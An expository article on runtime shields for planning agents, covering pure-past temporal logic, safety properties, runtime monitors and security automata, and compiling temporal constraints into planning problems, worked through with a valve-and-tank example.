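# Runtime shields for planning agents, and how to compile them into planning problems

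## Plans, state traces and safety constraints about the past

A shield is a safety constraint that some mechanism enforces at every step of an agent's execution. *Shielded FOND* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) took the term from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, and applied it to automated planning. A planner is a program that uses a model of the available actions to work out how to get from a starting situation to a goal. Some shields concern only the present, such as a rule that a robot's battery must never fall below a certain level. Others depend on the past, such as a rule that a valve must stay closed until a test has passed.

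Suppose a plant's log records three facts at each moment: whether the valve is open, whether the tester's green light is on, and whether the tank is full. The light comes on after a successful test and goes out when the valve opens. If an operator tests the valve, opens it, fills the tank and closes the valve again, the last line of the log is "valve closed, light off, tank full". The last line is the same if the operator skips the test. Both logs also contain the line "valve open, light off" from the middle of the job, so only the sequence of lines distinguishes the two cases.

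### The valve as a planning problem

A planning domain describes the situation in a form that a planner can search. Its fluents are true-or-false facts, here `open` (the valve is open), `pass` (the green light is on) and `full` (the tank is full). A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, so {open} means the valve is open, the light is off and the tank is not full, and ∅ means all three fluents are false. Each action has a precondition, which must be true when the action starts, and effects, which make fluents true or false.

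| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| test | valve closed | `pass` becomes true, or `pass` becomes false |
| open-valve | valve closed | `open` becomes true, `pass` becomes false |
| fill | valve open, tank not full | `full` becomes true |
| close-valve | valve open | `open` becomes false |

Fluents keep their value unless an effect changes them. The initial state is ∅, and the goal is a full tank with the valve closed. The domains of Bonassi and colleagues also have conditional effects and axioms. A conditional effect takes place only if a stated condition is true when the agent applies the action. An axiom is a rule that computes a fact from the current state, such as "the job is done if the tank is full and the valve closed". No action can set that fact directly.

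A trace is the sequence of states that an execution passes through, and a prefix is any initial part of a trace, up to and including the whole. The careful operator produces the trace

∅, {pass}, {open}, {open, full}, {full}

and the careless one produces

∅, {open}, {open, full}, {full}.

In classical planning every action has a single outcome, so a solution is a list of actions. The test has two possible outcomes, which makes the domain non-deterministic. If the agent always sees the whole state, the task is fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which the agent picks each action and the environment picks its outcome. A fixed list no longer suffices, so a solution is a strategy, a function from the states seen so far to the next action. Execution stops when the function returns nothing. The strategy needs the whole history because the right action can differ between two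 visits to the same state. At the start, in ∅, the valve rule forbids opening the valve. After a test that passed and a retest that failed, the state is ∅ again, but the rule taken literally now allows the valve to open because a test has passed.

FOND planning distinguishes between strong and strong-cyclic solutions. A strong solution reaches the goal in finitely many steps in every execution. Without the valve rule, "open, fill, close" is a strong solution because none of its actions has an uncertain outcome. Under the rule, the agent has to test first, and "repeat the test until the light comes on, then open, fill and close" is not strong because the light might stay off every time. It is a strong-cyclic solution, which may retry actions and reaches the goal in every execution that is *stochastically fair*, meaning that every outcome of an action keeps a non-zero probability of occurring.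 If each test succeeds with probability one half, the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. If a cracked seal kept the light from ever coming on, the fairness assumption would fail and the agent would keep testing forever. If the agent could also replace the seal, and doing so always turned the light on, it would have a strong solution under the valve rule: test once, replace the seal if the test fails, then open, fill and close.

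### Formulas about the past

To hand the valve rule to a machine one needs a language for conditions on histories. Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic (PPLTL) builds its formulas from fluents, "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two operators that look backwards, *yesterday* (Y) and *since* (S):

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Y φ | φ S φ

"Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from "not" and "and" in the usual way. The semantics, as De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, give it, fixes when a formula is true at position *i* of a finite, non-empty trace s₀, …, sₙ:

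- A fluent p is true at *i* if it belongs to the state sᵢ.
- Y φ is true at *i* if *i* is at least 1 and φ is true at *i* − 1.
- φ₁ S φ₂ is true at *i* if φ₂ is true at some position *k* ≤ *i*, and φ₁ is true at every position after *k* up to and including *i*.
- *Once*, O φ, abbreviates "true S φ": φ is true at some position so far.
- *Historically*, H φ, abbreviates ¬O¬φ: φ is true at every position so far.

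A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the last position. On the careful operator's trace the operators take these values (T for true, F for false):

| Formula | 0: ∅ | 1: {pass} | 2: {open} | 3: {open, full} | 4: {full} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y pass | F | F | T | F | F |
| O pass | F | T | T | T | T |
| H ¬open | T | T | F | F | F |
| open S pass | F | T | T | T | F |

`Y pass` is true only in the state directly after the green light, while `O pass`, once true, stays true. `H ¬open` is true until the valve first opens and false from then on. The *since* formula `open S pass` is true at position 1 even though the valve is closed there, because the left-hand condition has to hold only *after* the moment at which the right-hand one did. The formula is false at position 4 because the valve has closed, so it has not been open in every state since the test.

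The usual temporal logics of computer science look forwards instead. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as *next*, *until* and *always*, and its finite-trace version is called LTLf. Forward-looking formulas are hard to evaluate partway through an execution. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* gives the example of evaluating "p is true in the next state" at the end of a finite trace. One can argue for true or for false, but either answer may change when another state is added. The value of a past formula at a given position, by contrast, depends only on the states up to that position, so later states cannot change it.

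Some rules are also easier to write in terms of the past. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a 2020 survey by De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that a traveller must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. In PPLTL this is H(bus → Y(¬bus S ticket)): whenever the traveller is on the bus, as of the previous step he had bought a ticket and had not ridden since. The same construction would require the plant to run a new valve test before each opening, which the rule "until a test has passed" does not.

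### Safety properties

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally described a safety property as one stating that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a property is the set of traces that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a prefix that stays outside the set however it continues. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) calls this a "bad prefix". The careless operator's trace has the bad prefix ∅, {open}, because the valve has opened without a test and nothing afterwards can change that. "The tank gets filled" is not a safety property, because a trace that ends with an empty tank can always continue to a state in which the tank is full.

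Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, define the same class constructively. Each property is built from a set of finite sequences and contains exactly the traces whose prefixes all belong to that set. A past formula φ gives the set of finite sequences at whose last position φ is true. Requiring φ to hold at the end of every prefix therefore always gives a safety property, because a prefix that fails φ remains a prefix of every trace that extends it.

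Past formulas are sufficient for shields because the converse also holds. PPLTL and LTLf have the same expressive power, as the 2020 survey explains, so for any safety property of finite traces that LTLf can express, some past formula φ is true of exactly the traces with the property. If a trace has the property, so do all its prefixes, since a prefix without it would contain a bad prefix, and then the whole trace would lack the property. If all the prefixes have the property, so does the trace, which is one of its own prefixes. Hence a trace has the property exactly when φ is true of every prefix. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) gives the counterpart for infinite traces, a result from the early 1990s. An LTL property is a safety property exactly when some formula "always α" expresses it, with α purely about the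 past.

Here, "any safety property" means any that LTL can express. "The valve may be open only in even-numbered states" is a safety property by the definition above, but LTL cannot express it because it requires counting modulo two. The survey's second logic, which adds regular expressions to the past operators, can express it. The best known translations between LTLf and PPLTL can make a formula triply exponentially longer in the worst case, so the equivalence is of little practical use to someone who starts with a complicated future formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti advise writing the rule in past form from the start when that comes naturally.

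A system can satisfy a safety constraint without doing anything useful. Manna and Pnueli give the example of two computer processes that must never run certain stretches of code, called their critical sections, at the same time. A program that never lets either process enter its critical section satisfies this requirement, just as an agent that never touches the valve obeys the valve rule. A shielded planning problem therefore has two parts, a goal that the last state must satisfy and a shield that every prefix must satisfy.

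### "Until" and "since"

In its strong form, "a until b" means that b happens at some point and that a is true in every state before it. The valve rule does not require that a test ever pass, so it needs the weak form, which Bauer and Haslum define as "a until b, or else a always". Only the strong form requires b to happen eventually. That requirement is not a safety property, and no shield can express it, but a planner can treat it as part of the goal.

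Weak "a until b" becomes the shield a ∨ O b, "a or once b". If b never happens, O b is always false, so the shield requires a in every state. If b first happens at position *k*, the shield requires a before *k* and nothing from *k* onwards, because O b is then true. Both cases match the meaning of weak until. With "valve closed" for a and "test passed" for b, the shield is ¬open ∨ O pass, or equivalently open → O pass, which means that if the valve is open, a test has passed. Manna and Pnueli give the same equivalence under the heading of precedence, where a response q must not occur before its cause p.

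The formula "a S b" resembles "a until b" on the page, and as a shield it is a different constraint. Bonassi and colleagues work through it as an example. In the first state there is no earlier position to appeal to, so a S b can be true only if b is true at once. In each later state it is true if b is true now, or if a is true now and a S b was true one step before. A shield has already secured the truth of a S b one step before, so what remains is b in the first state and a or b in every later one. Both shields on the careful operator's trace, again with "valve closed" for a and "test passed" for b:

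| Shield | 0: ∅ | 1: {pass} | 2: {open} | 3: {open, full} | 4: {full} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬open ∨ O pass | T | T | T | T | T |
| ¬open S pass | F | T | F | F | F |

The first shield accepts the whole trace. The shield with *since* rejects it in the initial state because the light is off. If the light were on from the start, this shield would still reject the trace at position 2, where the valve opens and the light goes out, even though the rule was meant to allow opening the valve after a successful test. *Since* is better suited to rules like the survey's example, in which a robot has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination. As a shield, this rule requires the robot to start out decontaminated and never enter a dirty area without being decontaminated there.

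On the four states of the careless operator's trace, ∅, {open}, {open, full}, {full}, the formula ¬open ∨ O pass takes the values T, F, F, T. The final T is correct because the valve is closed again, so a check at the end alone would accept this trace. The formula can become true again after a violation, and only the requirement that it be true of *every* prefix makes the violation permanent. Checking the rule just once, at the end, requires a formula that covers the whole history, such as H(¬open ∨ O pass). The equivalent that De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti list for precedence is longer, O(pass ∧ H(pass ∨ ¬open)) ∨ H ¬open.

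Formulas with *yesterday* (Y) are also easy to get wrong in the first state. Bonassi and colleagues use a shield that requires a cleaning robot to be fully charged at least once in every four states, written as charged ∨ Y charged ∨ YY charged ∨ YYY charged. All the terms with Y are false in the first state, so the robot must begin with a full battery, although the English wording would let it wait until the fourth state.

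### Blocking actions and compiling constraints

At run time, a shield follows the trace as it grows and keeps the current truth value of its formula. When the agent proposes an action, the shield blocks it if some outcome would make the formula false. This keeps the plant safe, but it can prevent the agent from reaching its goal. If the agent's only plan is "open, fill, close", the shield blocks the first step and the tank stays empty. Compilation instead moves the constraint into the planning problem, so that the planner takes it into account before the agent acts. For the valve, one can add a fluent `tested`, false at the start, and give every action the conditional effect "if `pass` is true, `tested` becomes true". In every state, `pass ∨ tested` then has the same value as O pass has on the history, so the planner can check the constraint from the current state alone. With `pass ∨ tested`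 as an additional precondition of open-valve, an ordinary FOND planner, which does not support temporal logic, can return only strategies that test first. For arbitrary past formulas, one has to show that such a translation loses no safe solution and admits no unsafe one, and that the additional fluents and conditions do not add more work for the planner than they save.

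## Monitors for past-time formulas and the limits of enforcement, 1985 to 2005

A monitor reads a trace state by state and reports whether a formula holds so far. If it applied the definition of "a since b" literally, it would have to search back through the trace for a position where b was true, then check a at every later position, and this search could grow with every new state. A monitor can avoid the search by remembering the formula's value from one step ago.

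### Looking one step back

The formula a S b is true now exactly when b is true now, or a is true now and a S b was true one step ago. This rule follows from the definition. If a S b is true at the current position *i*, then b is true at some position *k* ≤ *i*, and a is true at every position after *k* up to and including *i*. If *k* = *i*, b is true now. If *k* < *i*, a is true now, and the same *k* makes a S b true at *i* − 1. Conversely, if b is true now, *k* = *i* satisfies the definition. If a is true now and a S b was true one step ago, the *k* that satisfied the definition then still does, because a is true at the one new position.

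The rules for *once* and *historically* follow. O φ abbreviates "true S φ", and "true" holds in every state, so O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true one step ago. H φ abbreviates ¬O¬φ, so it is false now if φ is false now or if H φ was false one step ago. Turned round, H φ is true now if φ is true now and H φ was true one step ago. The first state has no predecessor and needs its own column:

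| Formula | Value in the first state | Value in every later state |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | false | φ one step ago |
| a S b | b | b, or both a and (a S b one step ago) |
| O φ | φ | φ, or O φ one step ago |
| H φ | φ | φ, and H φ one step ago |

The compilations of Bonassi and colleagues use the same rule for *since*, with the remembered values stored as fluents.

### The algorithm of Havelund and Roşu

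At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu were building PathExplorer, a tool that looks for errors in running programs. Their paper *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002) describes a generator that turns a past-time formula into a small monitoring program.

The generator first numbers the subformulas so that every formula has a lower number than its parts, and the whole formula is number 0. The monitoring program keeps two arrays, `now` for the current state and `pre` for the previous one, each with one bit per subformula. At each event it updates its copy of the state and fills in `now` from the highest number down to 0, so that a formula's parts are always computed before the formula itself. It reads fluents from the state, evaluates "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way, and computes temporal operators with one-step rules like those in the table, using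 the old values in `pre`. If bit 0 is false, it reports a violation. Then it copies `now` into `pre` and waits for the next event.

With subformulas numbered 0 to *m*, each event takes time proportional to *m*, and a trace of *n* events takes Θ(*n*·*m*) time. The two arrays use 2(*m* + 1) bits, however long the trace is. Most of those bits can be discarded after each event, because only the temporal operators read `pre`. One of Havelund and Roşu's examples requires that whenever p becomes true, q has been true at some point and the condition "r or s" has not ended since. The formula has nine subformulas, so the arrays hold 18 bits, but the monitor only has to keep three values from one event to the next, one for each temporal operator.

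The valve rule ¬open ∨ O pass needs a single bit, for O pass. A stricter rule, that every opening of the valve requires a new test, makes a better example to run by hand. The valve opens in a state where `open ∧ ¬Y open` is true, so the shield is

(open ∧ ¬Y open) → Y(¬open S pass).

In words, if the valve opens now, then as of the previous state it had stayed closed since a successful test. The monitor remembers two bits, both false at the start: `was_open`, the previous value of `open`, and `cleared`, the previous value of `¬open S pass`. In each state it computes

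- opening = open and not was_open
- shield = cleared, or not opening
- new cleared = pass, or both cleared and not open

and then stores the current value of `open` and the new value of `cleared`. Suppose that the careful operator, after filling the tank and closing the valve, opens it again without another test:

| Position and state | was_open | cleared | opening | shield | new cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
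| 0: ∅ | F | F | F | T | F |
| 1: {pass} | F | F | F | T | T |
| 2: {open} | F | T | T | T | F |
| 3: {open, full} | T | F | F | T | F |
| 4: {full} | T | F | F | T | F |
| 5: {open, full} | F | F | T | **F** | F |

The plant is in the same state at positions 3 and 5, and only the remembered bit `was_open` distinguishes the permitted case from the violation. Position 5 satisfies the original rule because a test passed at position 1.

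Reusing the algorithm for a shield requires care with the first state. There, Havelund and Roşu give "previously φ" the value of φ itself, whereas Y φ is false. They reason that someone may switch on a monitor in the middle of a run, and that the best guess about the unseen past is that nothing was changing. If the log begins with the valve already open, the shield above is violated at once, but under their reading the valve was already open before the log began, so no opening has taken place. Their generated loop also tests the formula only from the second event onwards, while a shield has to hold in the first state too.

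PathExplorer's monitors run alongside the program and can run on another computer. Havelund and Roşu also planned to insert the monitoring code into the program, where it could raise an exception when a violation occurs and give the program a chance to recover. Either way, the monitor checks only the current run, so it cannot prove the program correct. Havelund and Roşu accepted this limitation because monitoring scales to programs that are too large for a proof.

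### Safety properties as "always p"

The monitor tests its past formula p in every state, so it checks "always p", and every LTL safety property can be written in that form. De Giacomo and colleagues trace the pure-past logic to a 1985 paper by Orna Lichtenstein, Amir Pnueli and Lenore Zuck, published five years before Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy of temporal properties.

Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, shows that the match between safety and "always past" does not depend on the logic. It holds for finite traces, infinite traces and the two together, provided that "past" can mean any condition on finite prefixes. Some of these conditions are impossible to monitor. For example, a rule could number all computer programs and require the valve to be closed in state *n* whenever program *n* would run forever. This is a safety property, because nothing later in a trace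 can undo a violation, but no monitor can check it, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever. A rule written as a past formula can always be monitored, because the one-step rules always give it a value in fixed time and memory.

### Monitors that halt the system

To enforce a rule, a monitor must observe each step before it happens and be able to prevent it. Reporting a violation after the valve has opened is too late to protect the plant. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what such mechanisms can achieve if their only response is to terminate the system when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are examples. By definition, the mechanism observes the steps of the current execution and has no information about future steps or what the system might have done instead.

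In Schneider's argument, such a mechanism evaluates each execution by itself, so it cannot enforce some security rules. For example, whether a program leaks the value of a variable x through another variable y depends on what y would have been in other executions, which the mechanism does not observe. The mechanism also cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the system might stop before taking them. If it rejects a prefix, it must therefore reject every continuation. Finally, it can reject an execution only after finitely many steps. Every forbidden execution therefore has a finite prefix whose continuations are all forbidden, which is the definition of a safety property.

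In one of Schneider's examples, a provider may do nothing after a customer pays except deliver the service. A halting monitor can enforce this by terminating a provider that does anything else, but the provider can still keep the money and stop. The requirement that every customer who pays gets served is not a safety property, because after any finite delay the service could still come.

Schneider specifies enforceable rules with *security automata*, machines that change state with each step of the system and terminate the system when they have no transition for the next step. An automaton for "send no messages after reading a file" has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The shield send → ¬O read expresses the same rule, and its monitor stores one bit, whose two values correspond to those states. A past-formula monitor that stores *k* bits can be written as a security automaton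 with at most 2ᵏ states.

A halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because any wait that exceeds the limit is a bad prefix, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the system halts. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting. The valve rule has the same problem if pressure in the pipe can force the valve open, because stopping the operator does not keep the valve closed. The monitor must also recognise every way of performing a restricted action, including ways of sending a message that are buried deep in the system. The system must not be able to alter the monitor's memory.

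### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model Schneider's kind of monitor as a *truncation automaton*, which either accepts the program's next action or halts the program. Their more capable *edit automaton* can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can still accept an action, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it can halt the program by suppressing everything from then on.

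Enforcement in their sense requires that the monitor's output obey the rule and that an execution that already obeys it come out unchanged. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by suppressing everything. Under both requirements, truncation automata enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty execution satisfies and that an algorithm can check on finite executions.

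Edit automata can enforce more rules because they can withhold actions. For example, a truncation automaton cannot enforce the rule that if a program does anything, it must eventually perform an audit. If the automaton halts the program at the first action, it cuts off executions in which the audit would have come later, and if it lets the action through, the audit may never come. An edit automaton holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then releases them in order when the audit arrives. If the audit never arrives, it releases nothing, and the empty execution obeys the rule. Databases handle transactions similarly, storing a group of changes and making them visible only when the group is complete.

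The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*, where an infinite execution is legal exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are legal. During a legal infinite execution, the monitor therefore always reaches another point at which it can release what it holds. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, since all the prefixes of a legal execution are legal and an illegal execution has no legal prefix beyond its first bad one. The property "every resource that the program opens must be closed again" is not one, because a program can open resource 2 before closing resource 1, resource 3 before closing resource 2, and so on forever. Each resource gets closed, but after the start at least one is always open, so the monitor would never release anything. This problem does not arise for programs that always terminate, and for them edit automata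 can enforce any property that meets the same two conditions. *Edit automata* (2005), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, assumed termination throughout.

In theory, an edit automaton could even enforce "the tank ends up full" on finite traces by withholding every action until the sequence ends with a full tank, but this would not work in the plant. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait to see what the program does with the reply, because no reply comes until the email has been sent. Similarly, the green light cannot come on for a test that the monitor has withheld, so an operator who waits for the light would wait forever. Actions whose effect depends on the time are also hard to withhold, and the monitor cannot insert some actions, such as those that require a secret key it lacks.

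### What halting leaves unsolved

A monitor that halts the plan "open, fill, close" at its first step enforces the valve rule but leaves the tank empty. Schneider considers an alternative in which the monitor notifies the system of the forbidden step and the system tries another. Some later shields for learning agents select the replacement action themselves. But a permitted action is useful only if the agent can still reach its goal afterwards.

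Suppose that every opening requires a new test and that the tester has enough power for only one. The operator runs the test, sees the green light, opens the valve and closes it again without filling the tank. The rule permits every step, so the monitor reports no violation. Yet the valve can never open again, so the tank will stay empty. The plant is in a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The mistake was closing the valve, which the rule always allows. Recognising this in advance requires knowing which actions will remain available and what they will do. A planner has this information in its model, but monitors as Schneider defines them do not have access to it.

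## Writing temporal constraints into planning problems, 1996 to 2023

A planner's model predicts the state that each action leads to, so the planner can reject a forbidden course of action before anyone carries it out. If a rule concerns the whole trace, the planner must check at every point of its search whether the rule still holds. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza did this with a planner that attached a temporal formula to every state it reached, describing what the rest of the trace had to satisfy.

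### Progression during the search

The formulas looked forwards, and the planner updated them by *progression*. This method uses the mirror image of the one-step rule for *since*: "a until b" is true now exactly when b is true now, or a is true now and "a until b" is true in the next state. The planner fills in the current values of the fluents, and whatever it cannot evaluate yet becomes the formula for the next state. The valve rule in its weak form, "the valve stays closed until a test has passed", progresses as follows:

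- If the light is on, the formula becomes "true" and demands nothing more.
- If the light is off and the valve is closed, the formula stays the same.
- If the light is off and the valve is open, the formula becomes "false", and the planner abandons this branch of the search.

The planner therefore drops the sequence "open, fill, close" after the first action. Bacchus and Kabanza used progression both for goals about the whole trace and for control rules, which reduce pointless search. For example, a control rule might prevent the planner from moving a block that is already in its final place.

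Progression only works in a planner whose search procedure handles temporal formulas. In 2000, Jussi Rintanen encoded temporal control rules in the operators, which describe the actions' preconditions and effects, so that planners without temporal logic could use the rules. Later compilations have the same aim. They make the planning problem larger, but they work with any planner that supports the features of the compiled problem, including better planners built later.

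### Automata and bookkeeping actions

Jorge Baier and Sheila McIlraith (2006) used finite automata to compile LTLf goals. A finite automaton reads a trace state by state, moving between a fixed number of modes, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting mode. In a deterministic automaton, the current mode and the next state of the trace determine the next mode. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next modes, and it accepts the trace if at least one possible sequence of moves ends in an accepting mode.

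For example, suppose the constraint is that whenever the tank is full, the valve must be closed then or later. Two modes are enough, "settled" and "owing", with "settled" as the initial and accepting mode. The automaton moves to "owing" when it reads a state with a full tank and an open valve, and back to "settled" when it reads a state with a closed valve. It ends in "settled" on the careful operator's trace, because the operator closes the valve after filling the tank.

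Baier and McIlraith's compilation adds a fluent for every mode and gives every action conditional effects that update these fluents. The automaton's transitions depend on the state after the action, but the condition of a conditional effect refers to the state before it. The compilation therefore uses *regression*, which computes what must hold before an action for a given condition to hold after it. For example, regressing "tank full and valve open" through `fill` gives "valve open", because `fill` fills the tank and doesn't affect the valve.

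The number of modes can be exponential in the length of the formula. If the goal is to complete *n* tasks in any order, the automaton needs a different mode for every set of tasks completed so far, or 2ⁿ modes in total. Twenty tasks require more than a million modes, although twenty fluents, one per task, would hold the same information.

In 2015, Jorge Torres and Jorge Baier avoided this growth by adding actions with which the planner carries out progression itself. After each action of the original domain, the planner breaks the pending formula into parts in a separate bookkeeping phase. For "φ or ψ", it chooses an action that commits it to either φ or ψ. For "a until b", it commits either to b now, or to a now and "a until b" in the next state. It also has to declare when the trace will end, because "always a" can only be fulfilled at the last state. A wrong choice leads to a dead end,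 and the planner must backtrack.

The compiled problem stays small, but its plans become long. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues report a 6,402-action plan for the largest block-stacking problem that a planner solved with this compilation (*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic (Extended Abstract)*). Only 104 of those actions moved blocks, and the rest were bookkeeping.

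### PDDL3 constraints and TCORE

Most planners read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its third version, PDDL3, came out for the planning competition of 2006 and offers a short list of trajectory constraints instead of a full temporal logic. De Giacomo and colleagues translated them into past formulas and checked the translations by comparing automata. In the main ones below, θ, θ₁ and θ₂ are conditions on a single state, and "start" abbreviates ¬Y true, which holds only in the first state:

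| PDDL3 constraint | Meaning | Past formula for the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| always θ | θ is true in every state | H θ |
| sometime θ | θ is true in some state | O θ |
| at-most-once θ | θ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | H(θ → (θ S (H¬θ ∨ start))) |
| sometime-before θ₁ θ₂ | θ₁ is true only if θ₂ was true in an earlier state | H(θ₁ → Y O θ₂) |
| sometime-after θ₁ θ₂ | whenever θ₁ is true, θ₂ is true then or later | (¬θ₁ S θ₂) ∨ H¬θ₁ |

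The valve rule is "sometime-before `open` `pass`". PDDL3 requires the test to pass strictly before the valve opens, but in this plant the light is never on while the valve is open, so the strict and non-strict versions of the rule are equivalent.

Luigi Bonassi and others published TCORE, a compiler for these constraints, in 2021. It uses regression instead of an automaton. *Always*, *at-most-once* and *sometime-before* are safety properties, so TCORE adds preconditions that block any action that would violate them. A plan can satisfy *sometime* and *sometime-after* later, so for each of these TCORE adds a fluent that records whether the constraint is currently satisfied, and adds that fluent to the goal.

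For "sometime-before θ₁ θ₂", TCORE adds a fluent `seen` that records whether θ₂ has been true. An action may not make θ₁ true unless `seen` is already true, and an action that makes θ₂ true also makes `seen` true. Classical planning has no uncertain outcomes, so assume for now that the valve test always passes. Regressing `pass` through the test gives "true", because the test turns the light on in any state, so TCORE gives the test the effect "`seen` becomes true". Regressing `open` through open-valve also gives "true", so TCORE adds `seen` as a precondition of open-valve. It leaves the other two actions unchanged, since neither can open the valve or turn the light on. If the valve were open in the initial state, TCORE would immediately report that the problem has no solution.

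For *sometime-after*, the compiler has to handle obligations that can recur after they are met. Suppose θ₁ is "tank full" and θ₂ is "valve closed". The additional fluent starts out true because the tank is empty. Filling the tank through the open valve makes the fluent false, and closing the valve makes it true again. If the operator then reopens the valve while the tank is full, the fluent becomes false again, and the plan cannot end in that state.

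Bonassi and his co-authors proved that a sequence of actions solves the original problem exactly when it solves the compiled one. They tested TCORE on 416 problems from five competition domains against the two LTLf compilations and three planners with built-in support for PDDL3. TCORE solved the most problems overall and in three of the five domains. In a domain where vehicles explore a planet, it solved three times as many as the next best method, Baier and McIlraith's compilation. That compilation did best in a purchasing and transport domain. TCORE is limited to the PDDL3 list, whose conditions cannot themselves contain temporal operators, so it cannot directly express the rule that every opening of the valve requires a new test.

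### The past-time encoding

De Giacomo and colleagues published an encoding for arbitrary past formulas in 2022. It uses fluents to store the values that Havelund and Roşu's monitor carries from one event to the next, so these values become part of the planner's state. Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove had used a similar technique in 1997 for rewards that depend on the past, but without proving it correct.

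The first step is to split the formula into a present part and a past part. A function called pnf, for "previous normal form", does this recursively:

- pnf(p) = p for a fluent p
- pnf(Y φ) = Y φ
- pnf(φ₁ S φ₂) = pnf(φ₂) ∨ (pnf(φ₁) ∧ Y(φ₁ S φ₂))
- pnf(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = pnf(φ₁) ∧ pnf(φ₂)
- pnf(¬φ) = ¬pnf(φ)

The result is equivalent to the original formula, but every temporal operator in it is inside a Y. For example, a S b becomes b ∨ (a ∧ Y(a S b)), which is the one-step rule for *since* written as a formula. The only fact it uses about the previous state is whether a S b was true there.

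The encoding adds a new fluent for each such fact: "Y φ" for every subformula Y φ, and "Y(φ₁ S φ₂)" for every subformula φ₁ S φ₂. The quotation marks show that the planner treats the whole expression as a single fluent. The rule that every opening requires a new test, (open ∧ ¬Y open) → Y(¬open S pass), yields two fluents, "Y open" and "Y(¬open S pass)". They hold the same values as `was_open` and `cleared`, the two bits of the monitor for this rule.

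Every subformula φ also receives an axiom, which derives a fact val(φ) from the current state:

| Subformula | val is true in the current state if … |
|---|---|
| p | p is true |
| Y φ | the fluent "Y φ" is true |
| φ₁ S φ₂ | val(φ₂) is true, or both val(φ₁) and "Y(φ₁ S φ₂)" are true |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | val(φ₁) and val(φ₂) are both true |
| ¬φ | val(φ) is false |

In the initial state, all the new fluents are false, because nothing has happened before it. After that, the actions keep them up to date. For every new fluent "Y φ", each action receives two conditional effects:

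- if val(φ) is true, "Y φ" becomes true
- if val(φ) is false, "Y φ" becomes false

The planner evaluates both conditions in the state before the action, so after the action, "Y φ" holds the value that φ had one step earlier. The encoding adds this same update to every action and, in a FOND domain, to every outcome of each action. Whether the valve test turns the light on or off, the fluents record the same facts about the state in which the operator started the test. The encoding leaves the actions' preconditions unchanged and adds no actions. If the goal is the past formula φ, the encoded goal is val(φ), evaluated in the last state.

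The formula a S b requires a single new fluent. On the trace {a}, {b}, {a}, ∅, it takes these values:

| Position and state | a | b | Fluent "Y(a S b)" | val(a S b) | After the next action, "Y(a S b)" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: {a} | T | F | F | F | F |
| 1: {b} | F | T | F | T | T |
| 2: {a} | T | F | T | T | T |
| 3: ∅ | F | F | T | F | F |

At position 1, b is true, so a S b is true regardless of the new fluent's value. At position 2, b is false, but a S b is still true because a is true and the fluent records that a S b held one step earlier. The original domain has the same state at positions 0 and 2, and only the new fluent distinguishes them. A planner with the goal a S b could stop at position 1 or 2, but not at 0 or 3.

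In the valve problem, O pass abbreviates "true S pass", so it adds the fluent "Y(O pass)", which does the work of the hand-written fluent `tested` from the first valve example. The complete goal, a full tank, a closed valve and the valve rule at every position so far, is

full ∧ ¬open ∧ H(¬open ∨ O pass).

The encoding needs one more fluent for H. The preconditions are unchanged, so the planner can still try to open the valve at the start. The formula with H then becomes false and stays false, so no continuation reaches the goal, but nothing in the encoding makes the planner abandon the branch. The three shield encodings of 2024 build on this one and handle such violations separately from the goal.

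### The correspondence theorem

Let τ = s₀, …, sₙ be a trace of the original domain, and let σᵢ be the set of new fluents that are true at position *i*. The initial values give σ₀ = ∅, and the conditional effects then determine every later σᵢ. Each trace τ therefore matches exactly one trace of the encoded domain,

(σ₀, s₀), (σ₁, s₁), …, (σₙ, sₙ),

and deleting the new fluents from that trace gives back τ. The theorem of De Giacomo and colleagues states that every subformula φ of the goal is true of τ exactly when val(φ) is true in the last encoded state, (σₙ, sₙ).

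The proof is by induction on trace length and, within each length, on the structure of the formula. In the first state, every formula Y φ is false by definition, and so is every new fluent. In that state φ₁ S φ₂ reduces to φ₂, and so does its axiom, because the new fluent is false. For a longer trace, suppose the theorem holds up to position *n* − 1. The last action set "Y φ" to the value of val(φ) at that position, which is the correct value of φ there by assumption, so the new fluents are correct at position *n*. The axiom for *since* combines them with the current state by the same one-step rule that *since* obeys, and the cases for "and" and "not" follow directly.

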